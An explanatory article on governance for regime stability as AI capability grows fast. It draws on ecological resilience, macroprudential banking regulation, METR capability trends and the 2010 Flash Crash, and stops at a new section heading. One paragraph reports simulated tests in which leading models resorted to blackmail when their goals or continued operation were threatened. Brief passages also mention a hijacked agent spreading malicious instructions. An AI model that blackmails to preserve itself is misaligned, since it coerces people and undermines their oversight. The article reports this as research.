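# Governance for regime stability under rapid AI capability growth

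## What regime stability means

Regime stability is the ability of a lasting pattern of institutions, rules and feedbacks to absorb shocks without tipping into a different pattern. The idea comes from ecology and the study of complex systems, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to use it. Most safety tests and rules for AI deal with one model at a time. For example, they address whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, or whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) does things nobody asked for. Researchers concerned with regime stability instead study whether the markets, infrastructure and public institutions around the models will keep working as AI makes events faster, larger and more tightly connected.

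"Regime stability" is a new and loosely defined term in AI governance. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) called for governance that addresses regime stability as well as the intent of single models, arguing that AI shrinks the margin for error. They did not define the term, so its meaning has to come from older work on lakes, forests and banks.

### Regimes and tipping points

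Regime stability concerns regimes only in the sense used by complex-systems researchers, for whom a regime is a way in which a whole system is organised. In ordinary speech, a regime is a government. *Ecological resilience* (2016), a short text from the US Geological Survey, describes a shift into an alternate regime as a change to a system with different core processes and structures, and gives the example of a thriving city that slides into a poverty trap. The city may keep the same mayor and laws throughout. Conversely, an election can replace a government while the ports, courts and banks carry on as before. The two senses are easy to confuse because writers sometimes use both in the same article. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) refers to autocratic regimes in one place and to an undesirable "system regime"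 in another.

A busy road has regimes too. Suppose a stretch of motorway can carry 2,000 cars an hour while traffic flows freely, but only 1,800 once a queue has formed, because drivers pull away from a standstill slowly and leave uneven gaps. These numbers are made up, but real roads do lose capacity in this way. At 1,000 cars an hour, drivers have plenty of room and hardly react when the car ahead brakes. At 1,900 cars an hour, the gaps are short, so when one driver touches the brake, the next brakes a little harder, and so on down the line until somebody stops. Now 1,900 cars an hour are arriving at a spot that lets 1,800 through, so the queue grows by 100 cars an hour, even though no more people want to drive than before.

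This example illustrates most of the vocabulary. Feedback occurs when the effects of an event act back on its causes. Balancing feedback counteracts a change, as when a driver who has dropped too far behind speeds up and closes the gap. Reinforcing feedback amplifies a change, as when the queue lowers the road's capacity and the lower capacity lengthens the queue. Free flow and the traffic jam are two regimes of the same road, and each tends to sustain itself. Beyond the tipping point, feedback carries the system towards the other regime instead of back to where it was. The passage from one regime to the other is a regime shift. Getting out of the new regime can be harder than getting in. Here the traffic has to fall below 1,800 cars an hour before the queue starts to shrink, although 1,900 cars an hour were flowing freely a few minutes earlier.

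The cars on the busy road had less slack between them than those on the quiet one. A system is tightly coupled when its parts have so little time, space or spare capacity between them that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can absorb it. Whole roads can be coupled in this way too. When a queue grows back past a junction, it traps drivers who were never going to use the blocked stretch.

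### Two meanings of resilience

We can measure how secure free-flowing traffic is by how long it takes to settle after a small disturbance, or by how large a disturbance it would take to cause a lasting jam. These measurements can give opposite results, and the ecologist C. S. Holling built a theory on the difference.

Regime stability corresponds to what Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, called "resilience", a system's ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among its parts. He used "stability" for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and considered a system more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, renamed both concepts. Engineering resilience is the speed of return, and ecological resilience is the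 size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it flips into another regime.

Holling's best example of low stability with high resilience is the spruce-fir forest of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that eats the trees, is extremely rare there most of the time. When a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of fir, its numbers explode and it kills most of the mature fir. Holling counted six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The outbreaks make the forest unstable, but they also allow the same community of species to persist over centuries. Between outbreaks the fir crowds out the spruce and birch, and without the budworm it would eventually exclude them. The outbreaks clear space, and young fir grows back.

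Lake Michigan's trout showed the reverse pattern. From 1898 to 1940 fishermen caught around six million pounds a year, with some ups and downs. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout had nearly vanished. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built, but lampreys were still scarce when the trout population collapsed. Holling argued that decades of heavy fishing had already left the population unable to withstand another shock, so without the lamprey, a change in the climate or a new competitor would have caused the same collapse. Anyone who judged the fishery by its steady catch would have thought it very healthy until then.

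Management can produce this condition by accident. In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters sprayed insecticide to control the budworm, which kept the trees alive and encouraged the pulp industry to build more mills. According to Holling, the spraying also left large areas of forest more uniform and more vulnerable to an outbreak worse than any before. Steady output hid this loss of resilience, and a failure would now do more damage because more mills depended on the trees.

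Resilience can be measured in a lake. *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) compares clear and murky lakes in farming regions. While the water holds little phosphorus, oxygen stays plentiful and iron in the sediment locks the phosphorus away. When fertiliser washes in and phosphorus rises, algae bloom, sink and rot. The rotting uses up the oxygen near the bottom, and the sediment then releases its phosphorus, which feeds more algae. Both states therefore sustain themselves. The resilience of the clear state is the largest sudden pulse of phosphorus the water can take without the lake turning murky. That amount shrinks as phosphorus builds up in the sediment over the years and eventually reaches zero, though the water may look much the same for most of that time.

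The distinction matters for an economy or institution only if it has more than one regime. As Holling pointed out, if a system has a single equilibrium, the only thing to measure is how fast it returns there. He also conceded that his cases were a biased sample, that few records were long enough to be useful, and that some badly disturbed ecosystems had recovered completely. So any claim that a particular market or institution has a second regime needs evidence.

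Tight control does not always end badly. Holling compared the ranges of body temperature that different animals can survive, which were about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded animals in water, and only 20 for birds and mammals, which hold their temperature nearly constant. Tighter regulation went with less tolerance, as in the fisheries, yet birds and mammals have flourished. Walker and colleagues explain that roughly a hundred million years of natural selection gave warm-blooded animals very strong controls that keep them away from the limits of what they can survive. Managed fisheries and farmland have no such history, and neither do institutions that run on AI, which are newer still.

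### Two sound banks

Financial regulators draw a similar distinction. *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) describes two idealized kinds of regulation, though real regulators do some of both. Microprudential regulation is meant to keep each institution sound, largely to protect its customers, while macroprudential regulation is meant to prevent distress across the financial system that would seriously damage the economy.

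Two hypothetical banks each have 100 in loans and 10 of their owners' capital to absorb losses. One lends only to offices and the other only to farms. Over ten years, each kind of loan has a 9% chance of losing 15% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 30%, independently of the other kind. A loss of either size would exceed a bank's capital, so each bank has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%.

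Now the banks prudently swap half their loans with each other. A 15% loss on one kind of loan costs a bank only 7.5, which it survives. It fails only if at least one kind loses 30% or both lose 15%, which has a 2.8% chance of happening. A supervisor who examines the banks one at a time sees each become much safer. But the banks now hold the same assets, so they fail together, and the chance of a double failure has risen from 1% to 2.8%. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, a paper written after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, contrasts the assets that each bank would like to hold with the spread of assets across banks that best protects the system.

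Whether this swap is worthwhile depends on how much harm a double failure does. If an economy can absorb one failed bank but not two, the swap may well have made it worse off. This is why Borio's macroprudentialist rejects the claim that a financial system is sound if, and only if, every institution in it is sound. An isolated failure can do little harm to the system, and institutions that all look healthy can still fail together.

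Borio also argues that banks create risk for one another, whereas a microprudential supervisor treats risk as something that happens to a bank. When markets look dangerous, it makes sense for any one bank to sell assets and lend less. If all banks do this, prices fall and every bank ends up in more danger than before. Examining any one bank would not reveal the problem, because no single bank has made a mistake. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Haldane and May used models of food webs and epidemics to study financial networks. They argued that before the crisis, financiers had designed ever more elaborate products to improve returns at individual institutions, with essentially no attention to the effects on the system.

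### One model and many

Most AI safety testing is microprudential in this sense. A developer or an outside evaluator takes one model and measures how often it makes errors, obeys harmful requests or breaks rules. A macroprudential supervisor would also want to know who relies on that model, what they use it for, and what happens if they all get the same wrong answer at the same time.

If every hospital in a country sorted its emergency patients with software that ran on the same model, chosen because it made fewer mistakes than any rival, the average patient would be better off. But when hospitals used different systems, ambulances could avoid a hospital whose software was failing by going to another. With a shared model, a fault would affect every hospital at once, and ambulances would lose that option. This is the same problem as in the loan swap, with errors in place of losses.

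In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give reasons to expect such shared faults. Many products now rely on a few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies adapt, so a small defect in one model can appear in many products. Attacks that work against one model can also work against others with a similar design. Their argument is mostly about what could happen, and they accept that an AI system with few connections to others poses less of this risk. The connections between systems are therefore worth examining in their own right.

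Feedback is another difficulty. Kolt and colleagues described algorithms that predict house prices and also help set them, because buyers and sellers act on the predictions. Such a model could push a whole market towards its own forecasts and then score well for accuracy. Testing the model alone might reward this effect, which would worry a macroprudential supervisor.

They also criticised the European Union's AI Act, saying its definition of "systemic risk" largely ignores how problems cascade unpredictably through connected systems. This is a little harsh, since the Act's full definition does mention effects that can spread at scale along the value chain. But the definition ties systemic risk to the capabilities of general-purpose models, and risk can also build up dangerously when too many institutions use ordinary models in the same way.

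In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) went further and treated AI itself as an emerging regime, made up of technologies, infrastructure, markets, institutions and habits that come to depend on one another. On this view, tests of single systems remain indispensable, but regulators should also look at how concentrated the supply of AI is and how easily users could switch to something else. The framework is conceptual, and the paper does not test it against data. It is useful mainly as a list of what an evaluation of one model leaves out.

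### Whether stability is desirable

A stable regime is not necessarily a good one; a traffic jam is stable too. Carpenter and colleagues observed that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient, and they insisted that anyone who uses the word should specify the resilience "of what to what". The time span and the source of support also matter. They give the example of the iron axe, which helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest and grow more food, until so little forest remained that the soil could no longer recover. A region that survives droughts on outside aid looks resilient only if the aid is ignored.

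Choosing what to keep stable is partly political. Carpenter and colleagues studied, among other systems, wool production in western New South Wales, which dates from the late nineteenth century, when pastoralists displaced the area's Aboriginal peoples. Aboriginal burning had kept the land open and grassy. The pastoralists excluded fire, woody plants spread, and the wool industry came to rely on public subsidies and price supports to get through bad years. Researchers can measure how well that industry withstands drought without considering what the displaced peoples would have wanted to preserve.

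Sometimes it is better to let a regime end. Walker and colleagues described cattle country in south-eastern Zimbabwe where decades of ranching had degraded the land and business was getting worse. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, many of the ranchers took down their fences, removed the cattle and turned the area into a few large wildlife reserves for tourism and hunting, a change that more resilient ranching would have delayed.

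The same choice comes up with AI. If hospitals cannot function without one company's model, a government may decide that it cannot let the company fail. Keeping the company in business protects patients, but it also protects the company's owners and market position, and it hurts rivals whose products might have made the hospitals less dependent on that company.

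## How faster AI progress could reduce the margin for error

A margin for error is how much can go wrong, or how long a response can take, before damage becomes irreversible or spreads through a whole system. Sornette and colleagues argue that societies have survived their disagreements largely because this margin was wide, and that AI is narrowing it. They focus mostly on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do), but think today's language models may already have a similar effect.

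### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that humanity has no single set of aims. Different groups want incompatible things, and combining their preferences can give a contradictory answer. Suppose three voters rank growth, clean rivers and low taxes. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers clean rivers, then low taxes, then growth, and the third prefers low taxes, then growth, then clean rivers. Two of the three prefer growth to clean rivers, two prefer clean rivers to low taxes, and two prefer low taxes to growth, so whichever aim wins, a majority prefers another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options either produces such loops for some groups of voters or breaks another reasonable condition, such as that no single voter should always get their way.

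In the past, contradictory aims could coexist for a long time because their effects were slow to collide. A nineteenth-century town might license a tannery upstream and a fishery downstream. The fish would take years to die, the next valley would be unaffected, and the tannery could poison only one river. Slow feedback, separation and limited power gave the town time to argue, sue and change its rules.

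AI weakens all three protections. It speeds up decisions, links markets and institutions more tightly, and gives people the power to do more. Old contradictions, such as those between economic growth and environmental limits or inequality and social stability, then turn into crises faster than institutions can adapt. On this view, AI could cause a disaster without being hostile or creating any new conflict.

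The claim that friction kept damage local is the weakest step in the argument. Sornette and colleagues themselves list climate change and mass extinction among the results of earlier technology, and neither stayed local or required AI. Friction may have been declining since the industrial revolution. AI would then be continuing an old trend, but the past would also have been less safe than the argument suggests.

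The paper's historical cases include the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in US share prices, and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, when a warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the alarm and reported a malfunction. These cases show that speed can be dangerous and that a human delay can help, but not how often faster systems become less stable, because the paper does not count the cases in which speed did no harm or prevented harm.

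Arrow's theorem also leaves more room for agreement than the argument implies. People who disagree about taxes and rivers can still agree on preventing a nationwide blackout. Sornette and colleagues accept that nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but say this gives little guidance on trade-offs. They are right, but a regulator who wants to preserve a margin for error mainly needs agreement on what to prevent.

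They make seven recommendations:

1. Focus AI safety on who controls AI, how fast they deploy it and what incentives they face, using tools such as liability and competition law.
2. Require developers to disclose which patterns of human dealing a model has learned, such as sharing, hierarchy and trade, and which ones they have suppressed.
3. Design institutions to cope with surprises, with overlapping regulators, stress tests and ways to pause deployment.
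4. Keep friction where it is useful, for example delays and extra approvals for irreversible decisions.
5. Watch for thresholds beyond which small advantages snowball, and develop early-warning indicators.
6. Give people broad access to AI without assuming that this will make them equally powerful.
7. Prepare for a change of regime, with boundaries that stop a breakdown in one area from spreading to others.

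Some of these conflict with each other. Overlapping regulators are also a form of friction, and they may slow the rapid policy changes that the same paper calls for.

### How speed uses up time

Sornette and colleagues do not put a number on the margin for error, but a hypothetical example shows how faster growth reduces the time to respond. Suppose banks can cope with forged identity documents until the number in circulation has grown 100-fold, at which point nobody trusts the real ones and the damage is irreversible. Growing 100-fold takes about 6.6 doublings. Institutions therefore have about 80 months to stop the problem if it doubles every 12 months, but only about 24 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

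In general, the time available is *d* × log₂(*M*), where *d* is the doubling time and *M* is how many times larger the problem can safely become.

| Doubling time | Months until 10-fold | Months until 100-fold | Months until 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 7 months | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| 3.6 months | 12 | 24 | 36 |

When a problem doubles every 3.6 months, a society that becomes able to withstand ten times as much of it gains only 12 more months. Slowing the growth to one doubling every 12 months more than triples the time before the problem exceeds what the society can withstand, whatever the initial margin. Late detection also uses up this time. If a society can withstand a hundredfold increase in forgeries but nobody spots them until they have grown tenfold, half the time has gone.

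Laws take a long time by this standard. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force about 39 months later, in August 2024. In that time, a problem that doubles every 12 months grows about tenfold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 1,800-fold.

Harm from AI may not grow at the same rate as capability. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from measurements of the tasks AI can complete, and nobody has shown that any harm doubles that quickly. Harm also depends on who uses AI, what they use it for and how well other people defend themselves. It may also grow in jumps. A model that can manage only eight of a fraud's ten steps may enable no frauds at all, and then a small improvement could make the whole scheme work. The 24 months is therefore an estimate of the time institutions would have if a harm kept pace with capability.

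### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tested AI models on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes.

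METR originally found that the longest time horizon among AI models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

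The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were consistently wrong by about as much as one person's speed differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The arithmetic above uses only the doubling time, so these results are mildly reassuring. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's stronger testers got the harder tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they really are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

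The longest tasks are the hardest to time. When METR (2026) revised its test in January, it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

Doublings of AI time horizons can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's leading models have time horizons far above 30 minutes, so the easier range below that cannot explain their recent gains.

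It is more doubtful that the trend carries over to ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks were unrealistic because a computer could score all of them, none involved other agents, and few punished mistakes. These omissions matter for regime stability, which depends on how agents affect one another and on whether anyone can undo a mistake. METR has since added tasks that need more judgement, and models did worse on them. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

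Data from real work at OpenAI also show much lower ability. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of AI agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. So the agents still failed at most tasks of a few hours, while the best models had a 27-hour horizon on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

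Naam is right about the level, but growth in the same OpenAI data is fast. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that rather low success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since people give agents different work as the agents improve. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate, which is the more relevant standard where mistakes have serious consequences. Even so, a problem that doubled every seven months would leave institutions 47 months in the example above, well short of 80.

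### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In its other study from November 2026, METR examined how quickly Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was improving its models. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal test scores, training information and staff interviews over 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. It gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR was confident that the acceleration was not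 caused by faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

Halving the 3.6 months to combine the two studies would be a mistake. Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but a point on the index has no natural size, so "twice as fast" might be a different multiple if the index spaced its points differently.

METR acknowledged other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

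Outsiders cannot check much of the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR does not accept payment from AI companies, but they give it access to models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

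If METR is right, regulators who look only at public products will notice changes late. thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once unreleased models are included. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. A six-month delay is a small part of 80 months but a quarter of 24.

The doubling time may also keep shrinking. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop in which a better model does more of the research, so the next model arrives sooner and developers have less time to check each model before it helps build its successor. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A problem that grew at the same rate would then grow 100-fold in 18 months, instead of the 24 it would take if the doubling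 time stayed constant. For now, Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

### The forecast of a transition around 2050

If every doubling took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Nothing real can double endlessly, so the pattern would have to break before then. Sornette and colleagues apply similar reasoning to human history. They argue that population, the economy and technology have grown faster than exponentially and cannot continue to do so, and they forecast a major global transition around 2050, plus or minus 20 years.

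The forecast draws on a 2001 paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted curves to world population and economic data. The simplest such curve is *N*(*t*) = *C* / (*t*c − *t*)^*α*, where *N* is the size of the population or economy at time *t*, and *C*, *α* and *t*c are constants fitted to the data. As *t* approaches the critical date *t*c, *N* goes to infinity. Johansen and Sornette estimated the critical date as 2052, plus or minus 10 years.

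Curves like this have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the world has a little over eight billion people. The researchers never expected an infinite population, and they were right that the trend had to break, but nothing in the curve indicated that it would break so early or so gently. It broke within a decade, as population growth peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s. Growth has since fallen by more than half, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

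The two critical dates are also about 25 years apart, although both came from the same kind of curve. A window from 2030 to 2070 is so wide that some major transition would probably fall within it even if the theory were wrong. The forecast therefore adds little support to the argument about AI, which does not depend on it.

### Would wide access help?

Sornette and colleagues argue that giving everyone the same powerful tool can make a system more stable, but only where people compete in a few fixed ways. Weaker competitors may then catch up, and nobody can dominate. If everyone in a spelling contest had a spellchecker, for example, they would all tie. But if every shop in a town had the same AI, one might write better advertisements while another designed its own products, bought out its suppliers and lobbied the council. AI opens up new ways to compete, and a few well-organised actors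 tend to exploit them first.

They support this with a general appeal to history, which is hard to test. The OpenAI report provides a little evidence for it. In October, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, up 105%. So the gap between the heaviest users and the median widened even within one company. But these figures measure how much AI people use, which may not be a good guide to what they achieve or how much power they gain.

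Equal power would not guarantee stability anyway. A thousand evenly matched traders can still all sell at once.

### Slow adoption and faster institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that AI will eliminate friction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from product development, which is slower, and from adoption by people and organisations, which is slower still. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital that gets a better model still has to retrain its staff and rewrite its rules, so we should expect much of the friction to remain.

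Others see similar delays in adoption. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl said they had to update their international safety report early because capabilities had advanced so much, but they also noted that people need time to fit AI into their work. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Pethokoukis (2026) doubted that a new record on METR's tests would by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

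For many harms, how fast AI use grows matters more than how fast AI capability grows. If a problem grew in proportion to hospitals' reliance on AI, and that reliance doubled every two years, the problem would take more than 13 years to grow 100-fold.

Slow adoption offers less protection against harms that need only a few users. A criminal group can use a new model on the day it comes out, even if most companies wait for years. AI developers also adopt their own tools very quickly. Slow adoption also does not prevent dependence on a single supplier, because hospitals could spend ten years choosing software carefully and still all choose the same model.

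When a problem's doubling time falls from 12 months to 3.6, an institution has to respond 3.3 times as fast to keep up. A law that used to take 39 months, for example, would have to take less than 12. AI may speed up institutions too, plausibly by helping officials draft rules, inspect records and find faults sooner. It is less likely to shorten elections, court hearings and public consultations, which take time partly so that people can object.

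Sornette and colleagues expect institutions to fall behind, but they do not measure how fast institutions can move. Companies can sometimes move quickly. OpenAI reported that its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. However, much of this growth came after a hacking incident in July that involved the company's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

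### What safer models can achieve

Sornette and colleagues also say that misalignment is structural, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of threats, ultimatums and unequal bargains as well as kindness. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users do not want. In simulated tests that Anthropic described in 2025, many leading models resorted to blackmail when their goals or continued operation were under threat. Sornette and colleagues say that safety training makes such behaviour rarer but cannot remove what the model has learned, so the behaviour may return under pressure. They still call the training essential for reducing risk in many situations.

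They also expect models to be cooperative by default, because most human writing comes from ordinary, fairly peaceful dealings, and they say that training on people's ratings of a model's answers strengthens this tendency. They claim that coercive strategies remain available to a model, but they don't say how often it will use them. If two models learned from much the same human writing, but one misbehaved in 32% of cases and the other in 1% on the same tests, that writing could not explain the difference, but their developers' choices might.

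It is harder to know whether good behaviour will carry over to situations that developers did not train for. Sornette and colleagues expect training to be least reliable where speed and stakes are highest. They compare this to human self-control, which often fails under stress, but they do not measure how often trained models relapse. Models may naturally learn to misbehave from people, but that alone does not show how far developers can reduce the misbehaviour.

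Even a partial reduction in how often models misbehave can delay harm. Suppose that growing use of AI doubles the number of harmful incidents every 3.6 months. Switching from a model that misbehaves in 32% of cases to one that does so in 1% would return the number of incidents to its level 18 months earlier, which is three-quarters of the 24-month margin in the earlier example. This gain would come only once. The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, and a low average rate would offer little protection if the better model failed everywhere on the same day.

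Governing models is also practical. There are few leading developers, so a regulator can test their models directly, and a developer can correct a fault in many products at once. These are benefits of the same dependence on a few models that worried Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen.

Testing AI models for cheating does not help when the models are doing what they should. Thousands of AI agents that honestly follow orders to sell if prices fall would all pass such a test, but together they could still cause a crash, like the cautious banks that Borio described.

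## How failures spread: amplification, contagion and shared dependence

Amplification occurs when reinforcing feedback makes a small disturbance larger. For example, a single sale can lead to a crash if falling prices prompt more selling. Failures can also spread by contagion, as when a hijacked AI agent sends malicious instructions to the agents it works with. A common shock affects many systems at once through something they all depend on. One bad update to a shared model could disable a thousand agents that have never exchanged a message, and cutting the links between them would not help.

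### How one event sets off others

The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number of further events that one event directly sets off. Suppose each sale of a share sets off half a sale on average. One initial sale then leads to 0.5 sales in the next round, 0.25 in the round after that, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*),

which is 2 sales in total, counting the first. If *n* is 0.9, the total is 10.

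The formula works only while *n* is below 1, and the total rises steeply as *n* approaches 1. Raising *n* from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about a fifth of a sale to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten sales. When *n* is 1 or above, a cascade can keep growing until there is nothing left for it to affect.

A system with a high branching ratio can look calm for a long time. If the number of sales that each sale sets off follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events, then at *n* = 0.9 more than half of all cascades end after one or two sales. The average cascade is still 10 sales, because a few are very large. A long run of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that *n* is low. Estimating *n* from market data is also hard, and researchers disagree about how close it is to 1 in real markets.

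The branching ratio, *n*, does not measure how fast a cascade spreads. Ten rounds take ten hours if people need an hour to react to each one, and ten seconds if software needs one second. So faster AI could leave *n* unchanged and still remove any chance to intervene. It could also raise *n* if software reacts to price moves that people would have missed, or lower it if software recognises false alarms that would have frightened people.

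Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, apply the same formula to investors whose AI forecasts influence the prices they forecast. They replace *n* with a quantity that rises with the share of institutions using AI, the similarity of their AI signals and the strength of the feedback from forecasts to prices. Without that feedback the quantity is zero, and similar AI traders would make prices more volatile without multiplying losses. They estimate that the quantity is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger.

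That estimate deserves some caution. It draws on the quarterly filings of 10,957 US investment managers from 2013 to 2024, which list what managers own but not how they chose it. Meng and Chen inferred AI adoption of about 70% from the growing similarity of portfolios, which could have other causes, such as the rise of index investing.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented cascade among automated traders took 36 minutes. The staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed it in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The main share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast.

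At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. This rule was open to feedback, because any increase in trading made the program sell faster. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times higher than earlier in the day.

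High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. But these firms make money by reselling contracts quickly and avoid holding many. Kirilenko and colleagues found that they and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net. They therefore could not absorb an order to sell 75,000. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

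At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange built it to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. It activates when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent at the time. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trade goes through until the exchange reopens the market with an auction. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

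By then the trouble had spread to individual shares and exchange-traded funds, which kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many came from ordinary investors, some of whom had left stop orders in place and forgotten that these would execute at almost any price. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

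The recovery followed the halt, but a single case cannot prove that the halt caused it, because buyers may have been about to return anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues still favour short pauses, because a pause followed by an auction gives traders a reason to bring their orders together instead of racing one another.

They also concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. These firms kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. Their study and the official report agree on most of this, but the regulators relied partly on an early version of the study, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The role of the big sale is disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never demanded an immediate trade, while the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart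 Yueshen found that about half of its orders did.

### Contagion among connected agents

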